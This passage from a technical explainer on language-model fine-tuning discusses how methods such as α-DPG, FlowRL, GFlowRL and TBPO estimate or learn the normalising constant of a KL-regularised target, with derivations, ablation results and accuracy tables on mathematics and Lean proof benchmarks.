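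One reason is that the error stays bounded as β falls. No weight exceeds one, so the relative variance per sample is (1 − a)/a, or 3 at this pass rate. Exponentiating a pass-or-fail reward keeps the relative variance below that value for any β. With normally distributed rewards, the relative variance would be exp(1/β²) − 1.

The samples also become more informative during training. When they come from the current policy, the correct estimate averages π_ref(y|x)/π_θ(y|x) over the responses, counting incorrect responses as zero. As the policy approaches the target, this ratio approaches Z for every correct response. In the example, 0.20/0.80 and 0.05/0.20 both equal 0.25, so at the target a single response would be enough to calculate the constant exactly.

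Most importantly, α-DPG tolerates a wrong constant. Using an estimate Ẑ in place of Z multiplies the first term of each correct response's pseudo-reward by (Z/Ẑ)^(1−α). The second term, −1, is the same for every response, so it does not affect the average update. If Ẑ does not depend on the sampled responses and the cap does not apply, an error changes a problem's weight in training but not the direction of its average update. At α = 0.999, an estimate ten times too low changes that weight by only 0.2 per cent. The ablation is therefore better evidence that α-DPG works with a poor estimate than that four samples give a good one.

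### Problems the model almost never solves

If the reference policy solves a problem once in 1,000 tries, estimating the constant with a 10 per cent error takes about 100,000 samples. Four samples include a correct response 0.4 per cent of the time, and 128 samples include one 12 per cent of the time. When none is correct, the estimated constant is zero, and Kruszewski and colleagues replace it with a minimum of 0.0001. The choice of minimum doesn't affect a group of four failures. Each has a pseudo-reward of −1, so subtracting the average leaves zero and the policy learns nothing from them.

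If one of the first four responses is correct, the estimate is 0.25, which is 250 times too high. At α = 0, this gives the correct response a pseudo-reward of 3, whereas the true constant would give it the maximum of 10. Even the exact constant would not help much, because the policy has to sample a correct response before training can reinforce it.

The ablation provides little evidence about such problems. The training set contained about 10,000 problems selected because they were solvable, and the starting model succeeded in 55 per cent of its attempts on similar test problems.

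A developer could get the same easy estimate with human preferences by setting w to the probability that people prefer y to a fixed comparison response. Z(x) would then be the reference policy's average win rate. But this target favours good responses only weakly. A response that always wins would have twice the weight of one that wins half the time, whereas exponentiated rewards can separate them as sharply as the developer likes.

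### Accuracy and variety

Kruszewski and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter model, DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-SFT, to write proofs in Lean, a language whose software checks proofs. They compared α-DPG with versions of group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that scores each response relative to the average reward of its group. The table gives the percentage of single attempts that succeeded on 200 test problems, the percentage of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts, and the entropy of the lemmas used, which is higher when the lemmas are more varied.

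| Method | One attempt | 256 attempts | Lemma entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 55.3 | 86.5 | 4.14 |
| GRPO, no penalty | 70.0 | 81.0 | 2.60 |
| GRPO, β = 0.1 | 60.7 | 87.0 | 3.94 |
| GRPO, bonus for unlikely proofs | 67.7 | 86.0 | 3.23 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.25 | 62.1 | 88.5 | 3.87 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.9 | 67.0 | 86.0 | 3.47 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.999 | 71.7 | 81.5 | 2.54 |

GRPO without a penalty succeeded more often per attempt than the starting model but solved fewer problems when given 256 attempts at each. Both GRPO and α-DPG with α = 0.999 made many problems easy but others unsolvable within 256 attempts. With α = 0.25, α-DPG made only three problems unsolvable.

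Developers can control this trade-off by choosing α, but the advantage over other methods is small. The best score for 256 attempts is two points above the starting model's, a difference of four problems. The scores are also noisy, falling from 86.0 at α = 0.96 to 81.5 at α = 0.97. GRPO with β = 0.1 has nearly the same theoretical target as α-DPG and gives results close to those for α = 0.25.

A policy that could match the target exactly would have the same optimum for every α. The differences must therefore come from the path training takes or from the policy's inability to fit the target. Kruszewski and colleagues do not establish which matters more, and tested only one model on one task.

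### A learned constant for each prompt

Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *FlowRL*, train a small network to predict log Z(x). It has three layers, takes the average of the language model's internal representations of the prompt, and outputs one number, log Z_φ(x). The policy and this network learn together by minimising the trajectory balance loss,

( log Z_φ(x) + log[π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] − r(x, y)/β )²

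Apart from a factor of β², this is QRPO's regression with a learned constant instead of a known one. The loss is zero for every response only if the policy is π* and the network's output is log Z(x).

Zhu and colleagues changed the loss to handle responses of up to 8,192 tokens. They divided the log-ratio by the response's length, because sums over thousands of tokens caused exploding gradients. They also rescaled the rewards in each group of eight responses to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, and reweighted responses from a slightly older policy.

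Dividing by length changes the target. For responses of equal length, it has the same effect as dividing β by that length, as Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) show in *GFlowRL*. Zhu and colleagues use a β of 1/15, so for 1,000-token responses the effective value is 1/15,000, and the penalty for leaving the reference policy almost disappears. When lengths differ, log Z_φ(x) no longer acts as a common normalising constant.

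On six sets of mathematics problems, FlowRL raised the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B from 23.0 to 35.6 per cent, compared with 32.5 for GRPO. With the 32-billion-parameter version, FlowRL reached 48.4 per cent, compared with 38.3 for GRPO and 43.3 for the best baseline, an older reinforcement learning method called PPO. FlowRL also did better than GRPO and PPO on three programming benchmarks, and a language model judged its solutions to be more varied.

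In the ablations, removing the reweighting lowered accuracy on the smaller model from 35.6 to 26.7 per cent, and raising β from 1/15 to 1/5 lowered it to 31.3. Zhu and colleagues did not test the learned constant separately.

### When the learned constant is wrong

Liu and colleagues tested this by replacing the network's output at every step with a random number, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 1 to match the outputs' usual spread. Average accuracy was 36.2 per cent, slightly higher than with the learned constant.

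FlowRL trains on the policy's own responses, which helps explain this result. An error of c in log Z adds 2c ∇ log π_θ(y|x) to the gradient of the basic loss. This term averages to zero over the policy's responses because their probabilities always add up to one. The error therefore adds noise without changing the average direction of training. Dividing by length and reweighting old responses make this cancellation only approximate. The noise was also small, since r/β has a standard deviation of 15 within each group.

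Larger errors may do more harm. The size of the gradient exceeded one million in 55 of 421 steps of a FlowRL training run, but never exceeded 6.2 with GRPO. FlowRL also failed to converge on two mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their network for each token. Liu and colleagues attribute these failures to the network that estimates the constant, which starts from random values and is trained for only a few hundred steps.

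Their method, GFlowRL, replaces the network with an average over the G responses to the prompt:

(1/G) Σ_i { r(x, y_i)/β − log[π_old(y_i|x)/π_ref(y_i|x)] }

where π_old is the policy that wrote them. For the basic loss, this is the value that best fits the group. Its expected value is log Z(x) − KL(π_old ‖ π*), so it is too low until the policy reaches the optimum. In the example with responses A, B and C and β = 1, it starts at 0.5, the reference policy's average reward, and rises to the true value of 0.768. Zhu and colleagues note that the developers of the Kimi k1.5 model used the average reward alone as a stand-in.

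GFlowRL also clips, or limits, the influence of responses that fit the target badly. The table shows average accuracy for Qwen2.5-7B on the six sets of problems.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 32.48% |
| FlowRL, learned constant | 35.63% |
| FlowRL, random constant | 36.19% |
| GFlowRL without clipping | 37.02% |
| GFlowRL | 40.92% |

Most of GFlowRL's lead comes from clipping. Without clipping, the group average does only 0.8 points better than random numbers. The comparison with FlowRL may also be uneven. Liu and colleagues report the same FlowRL and GRPO scores that Zhu and colleagues published, but they list 16 training responses per prompt instead of eight.

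The stronger evidence for dropping the network is that GFlowRL trained stably on both mixture-of-experts models. On the 30-billion-parameter model it scored 78.3 per cent against GRPO's 75.8, and on the 235-billion-parameter model it scored 83.4 against 82.4.

### A learned constant for each token position

A wrong constant matters more when training uses a fixed set of preference pairs. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *TokenRatio*, apply the Bradley-Terry model to individual tokens in a method called Token-level Bregman Preference Optimization (TBPO). At position t, they compare the next token of the preferred response with the next token of the rejected one. Each token's score, Q(s, z), is the reward to expect if the model adds token z to the text so far, s, and the reference policy writes the rest. The score satisfies

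Q(s, z) = β log[π*(z|s)/π_ref(z|s)] + β log Z(s)

This has the same form as the reward formula behind DPO, but Z(s) sums over possible next tokens instead of whole responses. At the first position, both responses are preceded only by the prompt, so the constants cancel. Once the responses diverge, the constants differ and no longer cancel.

One version, TBPO-Q, adds a small network b(s) that predicts log Z(s) from the language model's final internal representation. Let g_t be the log-ratio reward of a single token. The corrected difference at position t is

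d_t = g_t^w − g_t^l + β[b(s_t^w) − b(s_t^l)]

where w and l again mark the preferred and rejected responses. With the settings in the main experiments, the general loss simplifies to the average of

(exp(−d_t) − d_t − 1)/4

over all positions up to the end of the shorter response. For a single comparison, its expected value is lowest at the Bradley-Terry log-odds, as with DPO. Unlike DPO, it keeps pushing at least half as hard as at the start, even on pairs that the policy already separates well.

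The other version, TBPO-A, scores each token by its advantage, which is Q minus the average Q of next tokens drawn from the reference policy. These advantages average to zero under the reference policy, so the constant term equals β KL(π_ref ‖ π*) at that position. TBPO-A estimates this divergence with the current policy in place of π* and needs no extra network.

Both versions make the strong assumption that an annotator's choice between finished responses is also a preference at every position. TBPO also multiplies the position-level probabilities to get the probability that one partial response beats another. If the preferred token wins with probability 0.7 at each of two positions, the products are 0.49 for the preferred response and 0.09 for the other, which do not add up to one.

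Nguyen and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on preference pairs based on UltraFeedback. The table gives average scores on six tests of knowledge, common sense and mathematics. TDPO is an earlier token-level version of DPO.

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Imitation of the preferred responses | 63.82 |
| DPO | 66.24 |
| TDPO | 67.91 |
| TBPO without the correction | 68.37 |
| TBPO-Q, learned constant | 70.38 |
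| TBPO-A, estimated divergence | 70.50 |

Leaving out the correction lowers the score by about two points, roughly half of TBPO's lead over DPO. Without it, the loss counts the quality of the preceding text toward the next token. The drop is about three times the standard error from the choice of test questions, a figure that does not include variation between training runs. The two corrections score almost the same, so learning the constant has no visible advantage over estimating the divergence directly.

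The gains were smaller on Mistral-7B, where TBPO-Q averaged 60.95 and DPO 59.30. In a test closer to human preferences, DeepSeek-V3 judged the Llama models' answers to 200 HH-RLHF prompts against the dataset's preferred answers. It chose TBPO-Q's answer 95.5 per cent of the time and DPO's 87.5 per cent. Training with the learned constant took 54 per cent longer than DPO, and training with the estimated divergence took 41 per cent longer.
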